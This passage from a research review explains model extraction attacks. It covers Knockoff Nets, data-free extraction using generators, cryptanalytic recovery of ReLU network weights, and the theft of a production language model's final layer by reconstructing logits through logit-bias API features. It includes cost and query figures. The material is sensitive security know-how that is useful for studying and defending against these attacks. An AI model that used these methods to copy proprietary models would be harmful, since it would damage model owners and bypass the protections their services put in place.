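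Orekondy and colleagues tested the attack on four ResNet-34 classifiers, one each for general objects, 200 species of bird, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. They report that random, unrelated pictures produced good copies, even when the copy's architecture differed from the target's. The adaptive method saved queries or improved the copy in only some settings. They also attacked a commercial image-analysis service and made what they call a "reasonable" copy for as little as $30.

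The attack's inventors aimed for accuracy on the target's own task, but later accounts sometimes describe the aim differently. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the attacker as seeking a "functionally equivalent" clone. Anyone who took that description literally would judge the attack by functional equivalence, which its inventors did not aim for.

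### Data-free extraction: generating the pictures

An attacker with the wrong pictures can get a very poor copy. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy and tried to copy it using pictures from other data sets. They then compared these results with a new attack that generates its own pictures:

| Pictures sent to the target | Accuracy of the copy |
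|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% |
| Generated during the attack, 20 million queries | 88.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | at most 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | at most 37.2% |

The choice of query data mattered less for an easier target, a model that reads house numbers. Querying it with pure random noise still produced a substitute with over 84% accuracy.

The data-free attack trains a substitute network and a generator network at the same time. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The substitute learns to match the target's answers, while the generator learns to produce pictures on which the substitute and the target disagree. As the substitute improves, the generator has to produce pictures that reveal new kinds of disagreement, and the substitute then trains on those pictures.

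To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how a small change to a picture would affect the disagreement. The attack estimates this with extra queries, because calculating it directly would require working backwards through both networks, and the attacker can't see inside the target. Suppose the disagreement is 4.000 for one picture and 4.002 after a nudge of 0.001 in a random direction. The slope in that direction is 0.002 / 0.001, or 2, so moving the picture further that way should increase the disagreement. Once the attacker knows how the picture should change, ordinary training can adjust the generator's weights without further queries.

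A slope estimate from one direction is very crude, but Truong and colleagues found that it was enough if the attack repeated it many times. With one random direction per picture, the attack reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries. With ten directions, each estimate was better, but the attack needed 20 million queries to reach the same accuracy. The sign of the slope did matter. When the researchers reversed it at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

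The way the attack measures disagreement also made a large difference. Truong and colleagues added up the absolute gaps between the two models' logits:

L = |v₁ − s₁| + |v₂ − s₂| + … + |v_K − s_K|

Here v is the target's logit for a class, s is the substitute's, and K is the number of classes. Most work on distillation uses KL divergence instead. But as the two models become similar, the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so the generator learns little from it. Using KL divergence reduced the substitute's accuracy from 88.1% to 76.7%.

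The target returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits. Taking the logarithm of each probability gives the logits minus an unknown constant, and subtracting the average of these values removes the constant. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and foxes, this would give 0.97, −0.03 and −0.93 instead of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The method preserves the gaps between classes but loses the overall level. This hardly matters, because the true logits averaged almost exactly zero in all three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked. Skipping the subtraction cut the copy's accuracy to 73.2%.

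With 2 million queries, the attack produced a copy of the house-number model that was 95.2% accurate, one point below the target model. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached only 89.9% after 30 million queries, more than five points below the target.

### Why generated pictures cost so many queries

In the main experiments, estimating slopes took less than a third of the queries. Each round used two batches for the generator and five for the substitute, so training the substitute took 71% of the total. Even if estimating slopes had required no queries, the CIFAR-10 attack would have used about 14 million.

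The data-free attack seems to need most of its queries because it starts with nothing. Its substitute can learn about the task only from the target's answers to artificial pictures, whereas a Knockoff Nets attacker begins with real photographs and a substitute already trained to recognise objects. An artificial picture also stops being useful to the generator once the substitute agrees with the target on it. The published algorithm uses each batch of answers for one update and then generates new pictures. A Knockoff Nets attacker can save the answers and train on them repeatedly, and the size of the picture pool limits the number of queries.

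*MAZE* (2020), another data-free attack with a generator, offers some support for this explanation. A version that used a limited amount of real data needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries. Truong and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which the attacker makes a rough copy with whatever real pictures are available, then improves it with the generator.

### When "data-free" includes data

Researchers use labels such as "original", "unrelated" and "data-free" to mean different things. Some use "original data" only for the exact examples that trained the target, while others include any examples from the same source. Oliynyk and colleagues chose the wider meaning, so their category includes both attackers who have the target's training pictures and attackers who have only other pictures from the same source.

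Baltz and colleagues, whose work on near-equal copies appeared in the previous section, show how much this choice can change an attack. They split each data set into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing, then ran Knockoff Nets on the attacker's share. The original attack was notable because it worked with unrelated pictures, whereas this version gives the attacker data from the same source as the target's training data. Both experiments are reasonable, but they test attackers with different data, so sharing the name Knockoff Nets doesn't make their results comparable.

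Deciding whether data is unrelated can be just as hard. About 42% of the object classes in one of Orekondy and colleagues' targets also appear in ImageNet. The overlap was 15% for indoor scenes, 1% for birds and zero for eye disease. Researchers can report the overlap, as Orekondy and colleagues did, or remove the overlapping classes, though a real attacker would have no reason to remove them. Class lists do not always reveal an overlap. CIFAR-100 looks different from CIFAR-10, but both came from the same larger collection. Truong and colleagues give this as a likely reason why CIFAR-100 worked so well as a substitute for the real training data.

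A count of the attacker's pictures leaves out the knowledge that comes from pre-training. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, both the targets and the substitutes started from networks trained on ImageNet, so they had much in common before the attacker sent any queries. Atli and colleagues re-tested the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), again with an attacker who could use public pre-trained networks and received the full list of probabilities. A later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports their finding that a substitute with a different architecture did well provided that both it and the target were pre-trained. The attack is still realistic, since pre-trained networks are free and companies use them heavily, but it is unclear how much of the copy's ability came from the target. Training a second substitute from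 scratch on the same saved answers would help to separate the target's contribution from that of pre-training.

The same problem affects generators. An attacker can query the target using only realistic pictures from an image generator trained on real photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues count this as data-free, along with attacks whose generator learns only from the target's answers. They acknowledge that the category is debatable, because an attacker who can train a generator on unrelated photographs could have sent those photographs to the target instead.

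### Changes too large to measure transferability

Oliynyk and colleagues collected the transferability settings of twelve papers, which differ widely in how much they allow a picture to be changed. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.01 is hard to see. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier could sort correctly, so changes of that size can fool the target even if the substitute barely resembles it.

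The methods for making the changes also differ. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, in whichever direction most increases the substitute's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and adjusts the direction each time. Six of the twelve papers include a test at 0.03, so some of their results might be comparable if the method, test pictures and targets also matched. Architecture also affects the results, because adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks with the same design.

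### What does an attack cost?

Most papers report a number of queries, but this can be the total query budget or the number used before the copy became accurate enough or stopped improving. Truong and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 attack a budget of 20 million queries, but the copy had already passed 85% accuracy after about 10 million. An attacker who could accept a copy three percentage points less accurate would need only about half the queries. Some papers also don't count the queries used to label a validation set, which the attacker needs to check progress.

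*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey by three of the researchers behind the 2025 review, compares attacks by efficiency as well as effectiveness. According to the review, the survey's efficiency score is the number of queries divided by the number of weights in the target. The review also divides queries by the number of examples in the target's training set. Most attacks with real pictures used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while attacks with millions of queries used at least 100.

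These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. For example, attack A might copy a digit reader that has 100,000 weights, was trained on 60,000 pictures, and costs $2 per thousand queries. Attack B might copy a bird classifier that has 20 million weights, was trained on 6,000 photographs, and costs $0.50 per thousand queries. Both copies would be as accurate as their targets.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Cheaper attack |
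|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 12,000 | 30,000 | A |
| Queries per weight | 0.12 | 0.0015 | B |
| Queries per training example | 0.2 | 5 | A |
| Query fees | $24 | $15 | B |

Counting pre-training data can reverse the ranking again. If the bird classifier started from a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and those pictures count as training examples, attack B used only 0.025 queries per example, fewer than the other attack.

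Dividing the number of queries by the number of weights makes most sense for attacks that solve for the weights, as in the logistic regression example. A substitute that learns from examples doesn't recover the target's weights, so there is no obvious reason why twice as many weights should require twice as many queries. Dividing by the number of training examples comes closer to measuring the difficulty of the task, but it counts a thousand nearly identical pictures the same as a thousand different ones.

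If two attacks have the same target, all three query measures rank them the same way, because the number of weights and training examples is the same for both. Only comparing their costs in money can then change the order. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries, the data-free attack's 20 million queries would cost $20,000 and the other attack's 50,000 would cost $50. With other costs equal, the data-free attack would be worthwhile only if gathering suitable pictures for the other attack cost more than $19,950. Rare medical images could cost that much, but photographs of birds probably wouldn't. The calculation also changes if the target runs on the attacker's own phone, as Truong and colleagues point out, because the attacker pays no fees and the service can't limit queries. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that data-free attacks are a practical threat to complex models offered as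 online services, since real query limits can be far below a million.

Attackers care most about how much an attack costs, but published prices leave out much of the expense. They may cover the queries but not training the substitute or searching for a good architecture. Truong and colleagues say that their query totals exclude the queries they used to tune the attack's settings, and that its accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. An attacker who had to run a 20-million-query attack in full with five different settings would need 100 million queries. Researchers also have no agreed way to estimate what the original model cost to build, so they can't yet say how much an attacker saves by copying it.

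### Copying only part of a model

An attacker may want only some of a target's abilities. Someone running a wildlife camera, for example, might need only three species out of the thousand classes a commercial model recognises. In a 2020 experiment described by Oliynyk and colleagues, Okada and colleagues trained substitutes to copy image classifiers on only some of their classes. With the same query budget, these partial copies scored higher than substitutes trained to copy every class.

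Part of that advantage could come from the smaller task. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three classes but only a tenth with ten. To show that partial copying is more efficient, a researcher should test the full copy on the same three classes and make it choose only among them. If the partial copy still does better, concentrating the queries has helped.

Partial copying doesn't fit easily into the grid or the measures of effort. A picture from the target's own training set may be irrelevant to an attacker who wants only three classes, and the target's total number of weights is an even worse guide to the difficulty of copying those three than to the difficulty of copying all of them. Oliynyk and colleagues leave open whether partial copying is always easier and whether the same defences would stop it. An owner who judges the danger by how many queries a full copy needs could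 underestimate the risk to the most valuable classes.

### Repeat studies and benchmarks

Failed attempts to reproduce an attack are useful, but few are published. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce *MAZE* on CIFAR-10 and got a copy with only 45.6% accuracy, well below the published result. Their version reached 91.1% on a dataset of house numbers. *MAZE*'s developers had declined their request for the code. The failure doesn't show that the original result was wrong, since the paper may have left out a setting that matters. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their code and report negative results.

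Collecting results from different papers can't replace running the attacks again. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists the accuracies of targets and copies from a range of attacks. It finds that recent CIFAR-10 copies come close to their targets' accuracy, while older ones often fell well short, particularly when the copy and target had different architectures. Some of the apparent progress could therefore be due to easier conditions.

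Liu and colleagues ran six attacks themselves for their 2026 language-model benchmark, discussed in the previous section. They gave every attack the same query budget, the same target (Llama-3.3-70B) and the same smaller Llama model to train as a substitute. Four of the attacks used the same questions, drawn from twelve public data sets, so if one of these does better than another, the likely reason is how it trains the substitute. The other two generate their own questions from templates or follow-ups, as their inventors intended, so either the questions or the training could explain a difference.

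The benchmark also tests four of the attacks at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, which is more informative than a single maximum. But the number of queries is only a rough measure of cost for a language model, because services usually charge by the length of the text. Pre-training still complicates the comparison, because the target and substitute come from the same family of models and probably share much of their training data. The ranking could change with an unrelated starting model. For the tests of defences, Liu and colleagues switched to a different pair, Qwen2.5-72B and a smaller Qwen model, so a copy's score in those tests can't be compared directly with its score in the attack tests.

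## How much of a network's weights can be recovered exactly

An attacker can solve for the weights of a logistic regression model because its log-odds are a linear function of its inputs. A neural network built from ReLU units is made of linear pieces, and researchers have used this to recover the weights of some small networks almost perfectly. They have recovered only the last layer of language models, and only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

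### Solving for one unit

A ReLU unit is off, meaning it outputs zero, unless the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is positive. An input that makes this total exactly zero is a *critical point* of that unit. Between critical points, no unit switches on or off, so the network's output follows a single linear formula. The slope changes only where a unit switches, and the size of the change depends on that unit's weights.

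Take a target with two inputs and one hidden unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 4

The attacker knows the form of this function but none of its five numbers. Queries at (0, 0) and (0.1, 0) both return 4, so the slope there is zero. Queries at (2, 0) and (2.1, 0) return 13 and 13.6, a slope of 6. The lines through these two pairs of points meet at x₁ = 0.5. A query at (0.5, 0) returns 4, the value where the lines meet, which suggests there is only one bend between the two pairs.

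The attacker then steps 0.1 forwards and backwards from this critical point in several directions. If the network were linear there, the two outputs in each direction would add up to 8, twice the output of 4 at the critical point, so anything above 8 comes from the bend.

| Direction of the step | Output after a step forwards | Output after a step backwards | Sum minus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
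| x₂ | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The first weight is therefore twice the size of the second. If they had the same sign, their effects would add up to 0.9 in the third row. The result is 0.3, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The weighted sum is zero at (0.5, 0), so weights of 2 and −1 require a bias of −1.

Weights of 6 and −3 with a bias of −3 would fit equally well if the outgoing weight were 1 instead of 3, but rescaling a unit in this way doesn't change the network's output.

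The sign of the whole unit does matter. Weights of −2 and 1 with a bias of 1 have the same critical points, but the unit would then be on where the real one is off. In this example the answer is easy to see, because the output is flat on the side where the unit is off. In a larger network other units add their own slopes, so neither side is flat. For any number z:

3 × ReLU(z) = 3z + 3 × ReLU(−z)

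The two versions differ only by the linear term 3z, so they bend in exactly the same way. Measuring the bend therefore doesn't reveal a unit's sign, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs.

### Peeling off the layers

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended this method to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They treated the network like a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. Their attack recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate what the second layer receives, and then recovers the second layer the same way.

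An attacker who finds a critical point, where the network's output bends, doesn't know which layer it came from. The attack therefore computes weights from every critical point as if it came from the first layer. Two critical points from the same first-layer unit give the same weights up to scale, while points from deeper units usually give weights that match no others, so the attack keeps the weights that turn up repeatedly.

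In deeper layers, each critical point also reveals only some of a unit's weights, because on average half of the units in the previous layer output zero at any given input, and the weights attached to those units have no effect. The attack merges partial lists of weights from different critical points if the entries they share agree up to scale. One defence, TraintoDefend, trains the network in a way that changes how similar its weights are, which interferes with this merging. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a way of grouping the partial lists that gets around the defence.

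Small errors grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. The attack reduced the error by using the partial copy to predict new critical points, finding the target's real ones nearby, and solving for the weights again.

To find the signs, the attacker looks for a change to the input that moves one unit slightly above or below zero while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. Moving the unit below zero has no effect on the output, so the output reveals the sign. This works only if the layers become narrow enough for the attacker to control each unit separately. Otherwise the attacker has to try every combination of signs, and each extra unit in the layer doubles the work.

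Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tested networks of several shapes. In the table, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. The error is the largest difference between the copy's output and the target's.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
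| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The attack on the network with 100,480 parameters took less than an hour. The earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on the same architecture, and its copy had a largest output error of about 34. The newer attack's copies were far more precise, but the largest had one hidden layer, and the only network with three hidden layers had 1,110 parameters.

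### Finding the signs without trying them all

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search through sign combinations with calculations whose running time grows far more slowly. In its main method, the *neuron wiggle*, the attacker starts at a critical point of one unit and changes the input in the direction that affects that unit most, then in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change on to the output only in the direction that turns it on, so the direction that changes the output more is probably the one that turns the unit on.

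Other units also respond to the wiggle, and their responses sometimes mask that of the unit being tested, so the attack combined results from 200 critical points per unit. For the first two layers and the last hidden layer, it found the signs by solving systems of linear equations, which is faster and involves no guesswork.

"Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" tests its methods for recovering the sign of each neuron's weights on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. Recovering all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The "neuron wiggle" method, which makes small changes to the input and measures how the output changes, got 10 of 2,048 signs wrong when used alone on every layer, and all 10 were marked as uncertain. For the first layers, solving a system of equations needed only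 257 queries per layer.

This experiment started from weights already known up to sign, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, so it was not a complete theft of a network with a million parameters. They also describe tests by Foerster and colleagues, who found that recovering the weights up to sign was the main obstacle. In practice, both the 2020 attack and Foerster's version of it failed beyond the third layer. More queries didn't always make the uncertain signs clearer.

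*Navigating the Deep* traces the failure to two mistakes. The old method returned wrong values for a unit's weights when there were too few independent equations near a critical point to determine them, and it sometimes attributed bends from deeper layers to the layer under attack. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues added equations to fix the first problem and filters to fix the second. They then combined the wiggle with the linear equations, using the wiggle only for signs it could determine with confidence.

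The new attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only inputs and outputs. The relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. On much of the rest, the output depends on weights that the attack missed. This is an advance in depth, but each hidden layer had only eight units. The larger of the two networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had about 25,000 parameters, with only about 500 beyond the first layer.

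The new sign method also found every sign in a wider network, the same CIFAR-10 design that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used, while the wiggle alone got 15 wrong with up to a million critical points. This test again started with the earlier weights known. A single wrong sign usually prevents the attacker from recovering the next layer.

### Attacks that see only the chosen class

All these attacks use the network's numerical output. With hard labels, the attacker can't measure the output's slope and can only locate the boundary where the label changes. But the boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker can trace the boundary with repeated queries, find where it bends, and work out weights from the change in direction.

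The first such attack, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), needed a manageable number of queries but exponential computing time. It worked only on binary classifiers and was tested on networks with at most four hidden units. Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reported recovering nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units in four hidden layers. Its method is designed to keep both the number of queries and the computing time polynomial in the number of units.

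That result may not carry over to other deep networks. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, this network's fourth layer is strongly contractive, meaning it squeezes its inputs into far fewer dimensions, which avoids the problems they found elsewhere. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by other researchers, questions the claim about the resources the extraction requires.

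*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) attacked deeper but much narrower networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch on. Each copy agreed with its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The networks had been trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, so agreement on real images could be different.

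### Which assumptions have been relaxed

The 2020 attack assumes the target is a fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. It also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the full output, and that the target uses 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

Hard-label attacks work without the full output, at least on small networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses extraction when the architecture is unknown. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole picture. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their attack already covers convolutional networks,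 because a convolution is a fully connected layer with many weights equal to zero or to each other. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that existing attacks of this kind don't apply to the larger convolutional models it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic and have layers that widen.

Other work attacks networks that use units other than ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) lists earlier attacks on five alternatives, with results that depend on the type of unit and the form of the answer. The paper itself attacks a GLU block, which multiplies two sets of values together and is common in language models. The attacker queries the isolated block directly, which a customer of a language model can't do because other layers come before and after each block.

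Leaky ReLU networks may be easier to attack than ReLU networks. A Leaky ReLU unit multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so its output still varies when the total is negative. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha et al., 2026) compared the two types on an artificial network over eight runs. Its attack recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. But the attack had access to the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters, so the result shows how the choice of unit affects the method, not what an outsider could achieve.

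### The last layer of a language model

Most of the assumptions above don't hold for language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens, so an attacker can't make small numerical changes to it, such as adding 0.1. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, add that language models use other kinds of units, contain attention and normalisation layers, return outputs of limited precision, and are far larger than any network recovered so far. They therefore started with the last layer rather than the first.

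Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector of *h* numbers. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Llama 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens but a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, so every list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of the output layer's weight matrix. If an attacker collects logits for many prompts and stacks them side by side, the rank of the resulting matrix (the number of linearly independent columns) can't exceed *h*, the length of the hidden vector.

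Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Prompts A, B and C produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

| Token | Row of W | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. In every row, the logit for C is twice the logit for B minus the logit for A, so the third prompt adds no information. Further prompts would also give weighted sums of the logits for A and B, which shows that *h* is 2.

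Together, the columns for A and B also equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors. In general, the attack recovers W × G, where G is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that queries can't reveal W exactly in a standard transformer, because the earlier layers could compensate for a change to W. They also show that the uncertainty can be reduced. The final normalisation layer places the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched version of it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that fitting that shape narrows G to a rotation or reflection.

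Rounding errors in real answers make almost every column look slightly independent. The researchers therefore looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. For five of six open models, the resulting width was off by at most one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's service returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers steer the text by adding a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough bias would bring any token into the top five. An attacker could then subtract the known bias to find the token's original logit relative to that of the most likely token. By repeating this for every token in the vocabulary, the attacker could reconstruct the full list.

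With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

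Finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each of the two gpt-3.5 models. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer matched the real one with an average error below 0.0007 after the researchers corrected for G, and they then deleted the data.

The layer is a small part of a model, with about 131 million weights in Llama 7B, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and present the attack mainly as proof that an outsider can extract precise information from a commercial language model.

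### The same leak, found independently

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

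The guess that the width is 4,096, a power of two, is less certain than the measurement. Corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate, so the true width is probably no more than 4,650. But many models have widths that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 at 1,536 and GPT-2 XL at 1,600. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, as most known models of that width do. This is less certain still, since models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

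Finlayson and colleagues also show how the rank limit can reduce the number of queries other attacks need. Once an attacker has enough full outputs to describe the model's whole output space, they can work out a new full output from about *h* of its values. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the queries needed for one full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. This could help anyone training a substitute on full probabilities.

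OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI appears to have restricted access to log-probabilities, according to Finlayson and colleagues. They point out that an attacker who can still add biases can instead find the bias at which each token becomes the most likely. They estimate that mapping the output space this way would cost about $16,000, compared with $410 to $2,700 with log-probabilities. Removing the bias option would stop both versions, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of text.

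A provider could also hide a model's width by changing the model itself, which doesn't restrict what customers can do. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768 by adding extra columns to the last layer and feeding them random noise. The noise was too weak to affect the text noticeably but strong enough to make the extra columns look like real dimensions.

The method stops at the last layer because only that layer is a plain matrix multiplication with visible results. The layers below it are nonlinear, and their outputs are known only up to the matrix G. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* goes slightly further by studying the shape of the recovered hidden vectors. If there is a narrow nonlinear layer below the last layer, these vectors can spread across many dimensions while depending on only a few numbers. Measuring how many numbers they depend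 on gives the narrow layer's width, but not its weights.

### Reading the hardware instead

Side-channel attacks avoid some of these limits by assuming different access. An attacker near the chip can record its power use or electromagnetic signals, and an attacker running a program on the target's server can time the processor's memory accesses. Wei and colleagues, cited by Carlini and colleagues, recovered the sizes of all of a language model's hidden layers from the same server. To recover weights, attackers commonly guess a value, predict how much power each calculation would use, and keep the guess that best fits the recordings. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* argues that this is harder for networks than for ciphers. One likely reason is that a slightly wrong weight produces nearly the same result as the right one, while a wrong cipher key produces an unrelated result. Hardware signals can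 also support a query attack. Coqueret and colleagues used electromagnetic readings to learn which ReLU units were on, allowing them to attack networks that are not fully connected.

### Depth, attention and limited precision

Greater width may make it easier for an attack on a deep network to tell which units belong to the target layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues tested their method on the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 units. Of 189 candidate units supported by more than two critical points, only three came from the wrong layer. But merging the partial lists of weights becomes much slower as the number of critical points grows. The attacker may also never find the critical points of units that almost never switch on. Missing 1% of the weights can affect far more than 1% of inputs if those weights are used often.

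Query attacks that solve for weights cannot yet recover those of attention layers. An attention layer multiplies values calculated from different parts of the text, so its output curves instead of following straight lines between sharp bends. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list transformers and text inputs among the open problems.

Low precision is an obstacle even for a single unit. In the worked example, a step of 0.0005 would produce bends of 0.003 and 0.0015. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 4 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding would increase the first bend to 0.004 and erase the second. Larger steps would avoid this in the example, but in a network with thousands of units they would often cross other bends.

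Low precision might help an attacker recover the last layer of a language model exactly. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only a few possible values. Of all the matrices W × G that fit the model's answers, probably only one consists entirely of allowed values. Carlini and colleagues note that finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, though some cases may be easy.

### What learning theory proves

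Despite these difficulties, a network's outputs can in principle contain enough information to determine its weights. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Fefferman that the outputs of a network of sigmoid units, whose activation function curves smoothly instead of bending at a point, determine its architecture and weights up to changes that don't affect the outputs, such as reordering the units. However, the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs and doesn't show how to collect them efficiently.

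Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a network of three units can fit a given set of examples. Their result doesn't cover extraction attackers, who choose their own inputs and can look for the bends directly. For three-layer ReLU networks, Daniely and Granot have described an exact polynomial-time algorithm that uses chosen queries. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that the proof described earlier, about learning random deep networks, also doesn't cover attacks that use individual answers.

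No theorem cited in these papers shows that an ordinary trained network is hard to extract with chosen queries, or that a deep one is always easy to extract. The polynomial-time attacks assume that critical points can be found and that the equations have solutions, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack could fail in unlucky cases.

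## How much of a language model's ability can be copied from its text

Researchers who try to solve for a language model's weights have so far recovered only the last layer. To copy the rest of the model's ability, they have to train another model on the text it writes. In 2023, a widely read study concluded that this method copied a model's style more than its knowledge. Since 2025, student models trained on long written-out reasoning have improved much more, and researchers are still working out why.

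### Learning to predict another model's words

The attacker collects prompts and the target's responses, then trains a substitute to predict those responses. This is distillation, with the target as the teacher and the substitute as the student. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* writes the aim in a general form:

M′ = the model M in H that minimises Σ L(M(x), y)

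Here *y* is the teacher's response to the prompt *x*, L measures how far the student's output is from that response, and H is the set of models the attacker could train. For text, the usual choice of L is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ ln q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

*q* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the tokens of a three-token response, the loss terms, −ln *q*, are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Most of the loss comes from the third token, so training mainly makes that token more likely.

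An attacker who gets the teacher's full probabilities can replace the single token at each position with the whole distribution:

L = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × ln q_t(v)

Suppose the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.6, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.1. From the full distribution, the student can learn that all three words fit and how well each one fits. A single response contains only one of them. An attacker could send the same prompt 100 times and estimate the probability of "large" to within about 0.05, but that covers only one position in one response, and each choice of word leads to a different continuation.

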